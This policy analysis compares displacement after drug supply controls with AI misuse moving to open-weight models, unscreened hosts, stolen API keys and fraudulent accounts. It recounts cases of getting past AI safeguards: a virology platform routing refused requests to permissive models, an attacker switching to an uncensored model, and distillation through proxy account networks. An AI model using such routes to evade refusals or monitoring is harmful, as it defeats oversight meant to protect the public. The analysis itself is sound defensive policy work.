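OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, and users had been cracking the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. As the Niskanen Center explains, a 2018 study by Alpert, Powell and Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose sharply in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. According to Donahoe, this and similar studies found that the additional heroin deaths offset the fall in prescription opioid deaths.

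The comparison between states is reasonable, but the new pill arrived everywhere at once, just as heroin was becoming more available. If heroin reached the states with the most OxyContin misuse sooner, part of the change attributed to the pill would be due to heroin's spread. In West Virginia, falling opioid shipments may have done more than the new pill to shift deaths towards illegal opioids, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments and the release of an abuse deterrent OxyContin formulation on opioid overdose fatalities in WV*. Pharmacies there had received a lot of hydrocodone relative to OxyContin, so changing OxyContin alone left most of the supply unchanged. Mathur, by contrast, found that the Mingo County investigation reduced opioid deaths in West Virginia in the long run and did not push users towards heroin.

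Prescription drug monitoring programmes are state databases that show doctors which drugs a patient has already obtained elsewhere, which makes it harder to collect pills from several doctors. Gui and colleagues describe the evidence on their effectiveness as inconclusive, and cite work by Mallatt that links the programmes to more heroin-related crime. States introduced the programmes at different times, which helps researchers compare states, but often alongside other opioid policies, which makes the programmes' own effects harder to isolate.

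In October 2014, the DEA moved medicines that combine hydrocodone with another drug into a stricter legal category. These were the most commonly prescribed opioids in the country at the time. Patients now needed a new prescription each time they wanted more, and prescriptions for these medicines fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015.

Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, examined whether buyers had moved to the darknet, a hidden part of the internet where anonymous sellers take payment in cryptocurrency. About every two weeks from September 2013 to July 2016, they used software to record each drug on offer on 31 illegal markets and its number of customer reviews, and they estimated sales from the reviews. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US sellers, compared with the 6.7% their model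 predicted if the rule had not changed. Sellers outside the United States saw no similar increase.

What people bought also changed. Among the four main prescription opioids on these markets, fentanyl rose from the least popular in mid-2014 to the second most popular two years later. Hydrocodone, the drug that had become harder to get from a doctor, did not gain market share. Martin and colleagues suggest that buyers may have come looking for hydrocodone and then found stronger drugs on the same sites.

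The study gives good reason to suspect displacement but can't measure its size. It reports shares of darknet sales, not quantities, so it can't show how many of the lost prescriptions were replaced by darknet purchases. The 6.7% prediction is rough because it rests on only about a year of data from before the change. The share of illegal opioids such as heroin fell on US darknet markets after the change, though that estimate was only just statistically significant. Some of the growth may have come from darknet customers who switched from heroin to fentanyl, rather than from patients whose doctors had stopped prescribing.

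### Methamphetamine ingredients

Making methamphetamine is fairly simple, but it requires ephedrine or the common cold remedy pseudoephedrine. Only large industrial plants can produce these ingredients, so controlling them looks promising, and the US government has tried repeatedly.

Drug producers responded to each new law by switching to a source it did not cover, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). A 1988 law regulated the two ingredients as bulk powder but left out tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets and similar products. Laws in 1996 and 2000 limited larger retail sales but exempted tablets in blister packs. Many producers eventually turned to cold medicine from ordinary shops.

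A federal restriction on ephedrine distribution in 1995 did cause a serious shortage of methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled relative to its trend, according to a 2009 study by Dobkin and Nicosia (cited in Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015, *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production ...?*). Harm from the drug fell substantially, but only temporarily. The evidence comes mostly from a single national before-and-after comparison, so it is hard to tell how long the effect would have lasted if nothing else in the market had changed.

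Later rules focused on shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing either ingredient. These states limited how much each customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. In 2006, a federal law applied similar rules nationwide.

Dobkin and colleagues used the different starting dates to estimate the effect. The number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36%. The decline was greatest among the smallest laboratories, so production in the United States dropped by only about 25%. But the researchers found no change in the price of the drug, in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in drug arrests. Users apparently bought methamphetamine elsewhere, and the DEA reported growing imports from Mexico around that time.

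The measures of use were indirect. Drug tests cannot separate methamphetamine from other amphetamines, although methamphetamine accounts for over 90% of US amphetamine abuse. The workplace data also stopped in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. A small fall in use could have gone undetected, but several separate measures showed the same pattern.

Producers also got around the retail limits by recruiting groups of people who each bought a legal amount, a practice called smurfing. States considered two main responses. An electronic tracking system combines every shop's sales in one database, so a customer who has reached the limit at one pharmacy can't buy more at another. It does little to stop a group whose members each stay under the limit. A prescription rule requires each member to persuade a doctor first, but it also requires every honest customer with a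 cold to see a doctor.

Mississippi began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine in 2010. Cunningham and colleagues compared the state with a synthetic control, the method used in several of the gun permit studies. Over about two years, police in Mississippi seized 766 small methamphetamine laboratories, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic control. Cunningham and colleagues did not test electronic tracking separately, so their result shows what a prescription rule can add to existing limits but not whether it works better than a good tracking database.

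The price of methamphetamine in Mississippi did not detectably change. Users cut back little when the drug becomes more expensive, so a real shortage should have raised the price noticeably. The price probably didn't rise because roughly 80% of the methamphetamine Americans used came from Mexico. Small laboratories produced less than the remaining 20%, so a 77% cut in their output would have removed less than about 15% of supply, even before any increase in imports.

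The law still had benefits, because home laboratories cause fires, burns and toxic waste. In 2005, cleaning up laboratories cost about $29 million nationwide, and the injuries and deaths they caused cost about $32 million. But the total social cost of methamphetamine that year was around $23 billion, so even eliminating every laboratory would have avoided less than 0.3% of it.

Displacement can also happen in reverse. When Mexico restricted imports of the same ingredients in 2008 and 2009, activity at US laboratories rebounded. Controls in each country made production in the other more valuable.

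### When displacement is likely

These studies suggest several conditions that affect how likely displacement is. The conditions often occur together, and there is good evidence on only a few controls, so it is hard to say how much each condition matters.

The first is how concentrated diversion is. About 1% of the doctors who prescribed opioids accounted for almost half of all doses, so the DEA could make a difference by stopping a few of them. By contrast, home production was spread across thousands of small laboratories, which together made only a small part of the supply.

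Whether a buyer who loses a supplier can find another depends on how many suppliers are willing to serve that buyer, not on how many firms are in the trade. In 2014 the United States had only 374 opioid distributors, compared with more than 84,000 pharmacies. Most pharmacies that lost a distributor could still find another because any ordinary distributor would serve them, but the riskiest pharmacies could not because few distributors would accept them.

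Displacement also depends on how close, cheap and familiar the alternative is. Gui and colleagues found that distance deters people who misuse opioids more than it deters medical patients, so a lax pharmacy far away is a weaker substitute than one nearby. When they simulated closures in Miami-Dade County, closing pharmacies near one another reduced sales more than closing the same number spread across the county. But it also pushed a larger proportion of the displaced users to the black market, which can become more attractive when the nearest alternative pharmacy is gone.

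That next substitute may be worse. Suppose a control stops 100 people from misusing pills. If 70 of them quit drugs and 30 switch to one that is four times as deadly, deaths rise by 20%, because those 30 face as much total risk as 120 pill users did. The internet adds to the problem by making distant sellers easier to reach. The Brookings Institution's *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) warns that synthetic opioids ordered online and sent by mail may be harder to suppress than earlier foreign supplies.

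Established users are more likely to look for a substitute than people who have not yet started. In the appendix to Soliman's study, heroin deaths rose within a year of a crackdown on a doctor, while the fall in deaths from other opioids grew larger in the second and third years. We would expect this pattern if addicted users switch quickly and the benefit of fewer new users builds up slowly. Suppose a crackdown immediately pushes 30 existing users to heroin but prevents 10 people a year from becoming addicted. After one year it has prevented only 10 addictions, but after four years it has prevented 40. A short study would therefore tend to overstate the damage, and a control should work better if it is introduced before many people depend on the product.

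Finally, the effect on honest buyers depends on whether a control reaches only lax sellers or everyone. After the closures, most low-risk pharmacies still had other distributors, whereas the hydrocodone rule made every patient return to a doctor. Targeting does not spare all honest buyers, however. In Medicare data from three cities in Soliman's appendix, other doctors prescribed much less after the DEA acted against a colleague. Three cities are too few to be conclusive. Some of the prescriptions these doctors stopped writing may have been unnecessary, but others may have been for patients in pain.

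Targeting rogue doctors protects honest patients better than it prevents a switch to worse drugs. A rogue doctor's customers are more likely to be addicted than the average patient, so losing that doctor may send more of them to a dealer. Soliman sees a case for combining crackdowns with better access to addiction treatment, which would give these users an alternative to heroin.

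## Whether AI misuse moves to open-weight models and stolen access

A person whom an AI provider refuses or bans can look for a substitute too. Four kinds of supplier lie outside the provider's controls:

- open-weight models that people run on their own or rented machines
- hosts (companies that run open-weight models for customers) that don't screen requests
- providers in other countries with weaker safeguards
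- resold or stolen accounts on the controlled services themselves.

These routes differ in who could still stop the misuse. A company that hosts an open-weight model, or a foreign provider, handles every request and could screen it. The provider of a controlled service also receives the requests sent through a stolen account, though they appear under the account holder's name. If the model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else receives the requests or can screen them.

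### The gap between closed and open-weight models

How much a refused user loses depends on how far behind the substitutes are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, reported on 29 May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

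The lag in cybersecurity seems longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

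Such figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology, the field where misuse could do the most harm, so it is unclear how long a safeguard keeps a dangerous ability out of reach there.

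### What the gap is worth

Refusals prevent more misuse, and for longer, when open-weight models are further behind closed ones. Suppose a provider turns away 50 intruders a month, and all of them switch to the best open-weight model. Their attacks would have succeeded 50% of the time with the closed model but succeed only 30% of the time with the weaker one. The refusals then prevent 10 successful attacks a month, even though no intruder has given up. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, and the difference holds until then, the refusals prevent 60 successful attacks, compared with 40 if catching up takes four months.

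Once open-weight models match an ability, refusing requests for it prevents little misuse and still turns away honest engineers. But by then the provider usually has a stronger model with abilities that open-weight models lack. So controls can keep misusers a few months behind for as long as that gap lasts, but they can't keep any particular ability from them for long. This is a reason to put the strictest safeguards on the newest models and loosen them for abilities that open-weight models already match.

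For some tasks the gap hardly matters. A fraudster who needs convincing emails loses little by switching to a model six months older.

A published model also needs hardware to run on. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it presented as an open-weight model and which ranked third on a widely used index. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve them. An intruder who wants a model of this size will usually have to rent from another company, either the model or the machines to run it.

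### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into South Korean financial firms. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, counts seven firms and about 68,000 people affected. The security company CrowdStrike found configuration files and records of AI sessions in folders the attacker had left open to the internet. Its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), links this infrastructure to the stolen data.

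The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) identifies ARTEX, a Chinese penetration-testing program, as the main tool in the attacks. The suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). But CrowdStrike could not confirm this, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026).

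Much of the coverage also mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but it can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash and that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. It is unclear which model ran the other sessions.

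The attacker therefore combined an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with commercial services, and probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. At least some of the requests passed through companies that could have checked them. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a stricter provider had refused the attacker first, so the case is not evidence that misuse moved from stricter providers to these services.

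Avis argues that a register of AI users would not have helped catch the attacker, since CrowdStrike found the suspect through carelessly exposed files. But investigators can't rely on such carelessness, and finding a suspect after the attack did not protect the firms' customers.

### Offenders who switched

Better evidence of displacement comes from cases where somebody saw what a user did after a refusal or a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a platform that gave virologists covert access to US models from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and to evade the immune system.

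The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model any requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and an automated test checked that requests Claude would normally reject did not reach it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The case shows that risky research moved to other suppliers, which isn't quite the same as a criminal switching suppliers.

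Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied logs that attackers had left on their machines. One attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one (without the usual refusals), which did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

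These two cases and three others from Anthropic show where people went:

| Who switched | What stood in the way | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Virology platform | Claude's refusals | More permissive models |
| Attacker targeting Telegram apps | A model's refusals | An uncensored model |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Classifiers on stronger Claude models | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models |
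| Zhipu, the company that trades as Z.ai | Cyber safeguards on Claude Fable | Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model |
| Alibaba | A ban on nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | A second pool of accounts |

None of the five is a confirmed move to an open-weight model on the user's own machine, though the uncensored model may have been one. The last three stayed with closed models. This pattern partly reflects what providers can observe, since they may notice a banned customer who returns but not one who leaves and downloads a model.

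Other reports describe offenders using open-weight or foreign models but don't show that they did so because another model had refused their requests. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used and experimented with models that run locally. Malware called LAMEHUG sent queries to the open-weight model Qwen2.5 through the hosting site Hugging Face, according to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state campaign that used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. These groups may have chosen their models for price, privacy or habit.

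Many offenders have had little reason to switch to open-weight models or stolen access. Cisco Talos found that attackers' requests usually succeeded on the models they started with. Switching may look rare now partly because the controls on those models are weak, and it could become more common as the controls improve.

### Stolen and fraudulent accounts

An offender who steals access doesn't have to use a weaker model. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters switched to running their attacks on victims' keys when they found them, and used one key for about three weeks. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name.

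The thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers, not from the company's own systems. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The actor was seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

Stolen keys defeat identity checks more easily than they defeat filters. A licence only shows that the key's rightful owner qualifies, while a classifier still checks requests sent with a stolen key. If approved users also get a looser classifier, a stolen key gets past both. Some thefts should be easy to notice. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that one campaign using hijacked model access sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which a limit on volume could have cut short.

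Other users open accounts under false names. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security.

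Commercial proxy services supplied the accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 at once and hid the copying among unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The bans did not end the copying. Anthropic attributes another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

Controls on closed models are useful because open-weight models lag behind them, and copying can also shorten that lag. Anthropic reports that Zhipu targeted the cyber abilities of leading US models before it released GLM-5.3. That model now leads Epoch AI's cyber index for open-weight models, and the attacker in South Korea used it. Outsiders can't tell how much copying contributed to its abilities, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals' progress as copied. But if distillation works as well as Anthropic believes, a developer with fraudulent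 access to a closed model can release an open-weight substitute a few months later, without the original's safeguards.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety. Only 30 countries host public cloud facilities with the chips that advanced AI needs, so for much of the world, open-weight models are one of the few ways to run AI independently. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in return, people turn to unapproved tools or to providers outside Western rules, and activity moves from partly auditable services to ones with minimal oversight.

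Gomes adds that closed models still have weaknesses. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can remove a model's safeguards. In a 2024 experiment, researchers did this to an open-weight model and a closed OpenAI model, spending less than 20 cents on the closed one.

The paper's evidence for displacement, however, concerns chip smugglers and employees rather than intruders. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees used forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions, but an employee who wants a convenient chatbot is a poor guide to what an intruder will do after a refusal.

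The virology platform case better supports Gomes's point about the loss of oversight. Anthropic could no longer read the platform's requests once they went to other models. But Anthropic began its investigation because its classifier had blocked a request, so the refusal also exposed the operation.

Gomes prefers published models combined with chips that can verify how people run them, and doesn't recommend uncontrolled release. Gomes also describes a middle course in which governments restrict some access but subsidise monitored cloud services, which would keep more of the honest users where somebody can audit them.

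### What defenders can do with the delay

Supporters of restriction can accept that offenders will catch up and still value the delay. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its provider at first gives it only to approved defenders, who each month repair 15% of the flaws that remain. Intruders could find 522 unrepaired flaws if an equally good open-weight model appears after four months, but only 377 if it appears after six.

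This argument assumes that the right defenders get access and that organisations install the repairs. It is weaker where defences take years to build, as with many vaccines, though a few months may be enough to strengthen a later checkpoint such as DNA screening. It is also compatible with Gomes's middle course. A provider could hold back the newest abilities while governments made monitored access to older ones cheap and easy.

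### Applying the lessons of drug markets

In the opioid market, a few doctors accounted for a large share of the supply. Unauthorised access to closed models may be concentrated too, because individual proxy networks hold thousands of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shutting down one network could cut off many users at once, as closing a rogue clinic did. But the virology platform returned quickly, which suggests that a network is easier to rebuild than a medical practice.

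The riskiest pharmacies struggled to replace a lost distributor because hardly any others would serve them. A refused AI user needs only one host that doesn't screen its users, and anyone with enough computing hardware can become a host by downloading an open-weight model. This availability of other suppliers should make displacement more common in AI than it was among those pharmacies.

Distance deterred many people who misused opioids, but it hardly matters online. Switching is also easy because a tool such as Claude Code can run on a different company's model. Price doesn't keep users on the controlled services either. At its release, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, though Kimi K3 ran at less than half the speed.

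The quality of the substitute gives more reason for optimism, because a substitute model is usually weaker than the original, while heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced. According to Anthropic, the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from the older Claude models. But a weaker model with no monitoring could still be more dangerous if monitoring would have stopped the attack.

Addicted users looked for substitutes quickly, while controls kept other people from starting. State hackers and established criminal groups resemble the addicted users because they have the skill and money to set up another model. Novices depend more on the service at hand, and some may give up after a refusal, though nobody has measured how many. Controls should therefore deter novices most, especially if providers introduce them before people get used to unrestricted help.

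Controls that affected every patient caused more collateral damage than controls aimed at lax suppliers, and broad AI safeguards have a similar problem. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. When honest scientists leave because of refusals and pay permissive suppliers instead, they help keep those suppliers in business for everyone else.

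The comparison with drugs fails because people can copy model files. When the DEA closes a pharmacy, its customers eventually use up the pills they have. Closing a model's original publisher doesn't stop people who already have the file from using it indefinitely or making unlimited copies, which nobody can recall.

Computing power is more like pills, because every answer uses some of it and large models use a lot. Controls on hosts and sellers of computing power could therefore still reduce the supply of a large open-weight model after its release. They would do little to limit the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

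### Duties that could reach these suppliers

Nobody can recall a published model, so a duty on its developer has to apply before release. The developer could remove the model's safeguards, as users can, and test it for dangerous abilities. It could then delay publication if the model would give misusers something they can't already get. The delay achieves little if an equally capable model is already public. A government can also enforce such a duty only on developers within its jurisdiction, and some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, came from Chinese companies.

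Thresholds based on size would miss some models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and places stricter duties on its provider, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Gomes notes that models small enough to run locally may fall below that threshold. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that the person who does it is also unlikely to take on a provider's duties.

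Hosts are easier to regulate because they handle requests continuously. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers could use the same classifiers and account reviews as the provider of a closed one, and the law could require this regardless of who trained the model. Hugging Face, for example, could have screened LAMEHUG's queries. A site that only distributes files can do less, but it could refuse to list versions that their makers advertise as free of safeguards. Some customers would then move to hosts abroad, just as pharmacy customers drove to other counties, but the rule would still help if those hosts were slower, more expensive or less reliable.

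A user who wants to avoid hosts can rent machines and run the model privately. The seller of computing power can check that customer's identity, and Gomes lists liability for sellers who take too little care. Such checks would have applied to a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for attack drones and also rented a machine to train their own model. But the seller normally can't tell what a customer's model is doing, and an intruder's rental may look like a start-up's. The chips Gomes proposes might reveal more, but older chips would lack the feature, and governments could misuse it to watch lawful users.

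Customers and providers have to share the work of preventing misuse of stolen API keys. Customers can replace keys often, keep them out of published code and set spending limits, while providers can suspend a key if its traffic suddenly changes. Customers who pay for the stolen computing but not for the harm done with it have too little reason to take these precautions.

Export rules could in principle apply to foreign providers if their own governments adopted them. A government could require developers to get a licence before offering a powerful model to users abroad, and make safety testing a condition of the licence. The rule would have to cover access through websites and APIs as well as published files, because an intruder in another country can use either. If it exempted open-source releases, it would leave out the models that most need testing before the first download.

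## Who watches the end user when access is resold

Even a provider that a government can regulate may know only the app maker or cloud platform that buys from it. A duty to know the customer therefore stops at least one step short of the person who types the request.

Suppose a coding assistant has 50,000 users who send 2 million requests a month, and one of them is an intruder who sends 400. The model provider sees one customer whose traffic is 99.98% harmless. Its classifier may catch some of the 400 requests, but the provider can't review them together unless something identifies them as coming from the same person. Closing the customer's account would cut off the other 49,999 users. Opioid manufacturers had a similar problem because they sold to distributors, who sold to the pharmacies that served patients.

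### Complex supply chains and opioid sales

The researchers Attari and Helm found that pharmacies with more complex supply chains dispensed more opioids. A one-unit rise in their measure of complexity was associated with 16% more dispensing. Pharmacies that added one supplier went on to dispense about 4% more in total, and ordering from one more geographic region was associated with an increase of about 13% (WFIU/WTIU, 2024). For a pharmacy that dispensed 10,000 pills a month, those increases would be about 400 and 1,300 pills.

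According to Attari, many small shipments from different suppliers are harder for the DEA to track. The agency divides its monitoring into 23 areas, and news of a suspicious order in one area doesn't always reach the others.

The study tracks what pharmacies ordered and from where, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A pharmacy whose legitimate business is growing may also add a supplier, especially if its first distributor limits its orders. More dispensing also doesn't necessarily mean more diversion, and researchers can't check this in the federal shipment database because it has no data on sales to patients (DEA, 2019).

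There is some evidence that tracing drugs through the supply chain helps. Yang and Mishra (2025), in *Diversion in Prescription Opioid Supply Chains*, studied a federal law that requires companies to keep and pass on records as medicines change hands. They compared states by how many prescription opioids the authorities had seized before the law. Each standard deviation (a measure of spread) of higher earlier seizures was associated with a further 10.2% fall in prescription opioid deaths after the law (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 16.6%) and a further 9.3% fall in treatment admissions (1.1% to 16.9%). These results are consistent with tracing reducing diversion, but states with many seizures had a bigger problem to begin with and may have taken other measures at the same time.

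### The customer's customer

In July 2017 Mallinckrodt, one of the largest makers of generic oxycodone, agreed to pay $35 million to settle federal claims about its monitoring and record-keeping. The government alleged that between 2008 and 2011 the company had supplied distributors with more and more oxycodone without reporting suspicious orders.

*Mallinckrodt agrees to pay record $35 million settlement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York) explains how a manufacturer could watch pharmacies it never dealt with. Manufacturers give distributors discounts, called chargebacks, on sales to certain pharmacies and clinics. To claim the discount, the distributor tells the manufacturer what each pharmacy or clinic bought, so Mallinckrodt already had records of its distributors' sales. The settlement applied the principle of "know your customer's customer", as the government put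 it, by requiring the company to analyse these records and report suspicious sales to the DEA.

Mallinckrodt denied breaking the rule on suspicious orders. Its lawyers, Ropes & Gray (2017), called the legal basis for monitoring customers' customers "uncertain at best". The case settled, so no court decided the question. Terry (2019), in *Shouldn't there be a law against reckless opioid sales?*, notes that the DEA had never before stated the duty in this form. By then the alleged failures were at least six years old.

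The chargeback method is cheap because it uses data the company collects anyway, but a sale that earns no discount may leave no record with the manufacturer. The clearinghouse that three large distributors later agreed to fund was meant to see more. Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse* (2022) called for:

- sales data from all three distributors, daily or nearly so
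- the names of pharmacies that a distributor had dropped or turned away over concerns about controlled drugs
- where possible, records of prescriptions, including a code for each patient, the prescriber and the method of payment.

Each distributor would see a pharmacy's total orders but not which competitors had filled them. In a later phase, the clearinghouse might check orders itself and tell distributors which ones to hold before shipping.

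When access is resold, an AI provider can often read exactly what its model wrote but doesn't know which end user it was written for. Mallinckrodt, by contrast, could see which pharmacy bought its pills but not what happened to them afterwards.

### Selling on looser cybersecurity safeguards

App makers can serve their own customers through an ordinary API account, with the model's normal safeguards in place. Providers give approved security professionals looser safeguards, but are much stricter about whom those professionals can serve with them. Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers an organisation's own systems and some independent research. Work for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic decides what to allow based on how directly the client can use the model.

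| Type of offering | What the client can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other kind of product, such as one that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available |

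Each service or product needs its own approval, and a named company officer has to sign off on it. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its access.

OpenAI bars customers of its Daybreak programme from reselling access, relaying other people's requests or building the looser safeguards into anything their own customers use. Companies that want to serve clients can apply to the separate *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, which offers two options similar to those Anthropic allows. A partner can build approved abilities into a product with limited functions, or have its trained staff operate the model and give the client the result.

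Partners in OpenAI's Daybreak program include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's announcement, reprinted in Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, access to the model stays with the partner. Safeguards "can include" identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to requiring any particular safeguard in every case.

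Under a managed service, a hospital that hires a testing firm never becomes a user of the model. The firm's testers use it, and the provider has vetted the firm. But an intruder could still pose as a client and ask an honest firm to attack someone else's network. Only the firm can find this out, so it has to check that the client owns the systems it wants tested.

### What cloud platforms pass on

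A customer who uses Claude through a cloud platform can apply for cyber access by linking the cloud account to an Anthropic account. An administrator proves control of the cloud account by running a command or completing a similar setup step. Anthropic then knows which verified organisation is buying access, though that organisation may be an app maker with thousands of users of its own.

Platforms differ in how much of their customers' text they share with the model provider. To use Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from many companies, had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) contrasted this with earlier models, whose data had stayed with Amazon.

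Amazon has since changed the rule. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps text from Fable models for up to 30 days, may review it itself, and shares none of it with the model's provider. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, people review only traffic that a classifier has flagged. But Anthropic restricts cyber access on Bedrock, saying the service doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. The two companies may mean different kinds of review, or one of the descriptions may be out of date.

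Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for models it classes as advanced, including Claude Fable and several OpenAI models, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google and the model's provider run automated tools on the logs. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic.

According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic runs the Claude models offered on Microsoft's Foundry platform and processes the prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. An investigator would therefore need Anthropic's records for the text of a prompt and Microsoft's for the customer's name. If the customer is an app maker, the investigator would also need the app maker's records to find the person who sent the request.

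### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide a general-purpose model, companies that build products on it, and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank whose staff use a coding assistant is a deployer, but someone using the same assistant for a private project is not.

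| Role | Main duties relevant here |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, and report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Company that builds a product on the model | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious |
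| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, with some exceptions |

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

The Act has much heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that builds one must consider foreseeable misuse and design the system to keep logs. The deployer must monitor the system and tell that company about serious incidents. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They would do little about the intruder in the example, because a general coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system.

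The model's provider therefore has to tell the maker of an ordinary app about the model, but the app maker has no general duty to tell the provider about a suspicious user. The Act also doesn't require either of them to verify every user's identity. A voluntary code of practice for model providers mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one way to reduce systemic risk. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only after an incident has happened, whereas a drug distributor has to report an order that merely looks suspicious.

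### Banning resale

A ban on resale keeps the provider dealing directly with everyone who uses the model. It suits the most dangerous abilities, because relatively few people need them and the provider can vet each person.

A ban on reselling access burdens organisations that would rather buy a finished product than apply for access themselves. A small hospital may have no security staff who could qualify, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI allow managed services. A ban on reselling ordinary API access would close most of the app market.

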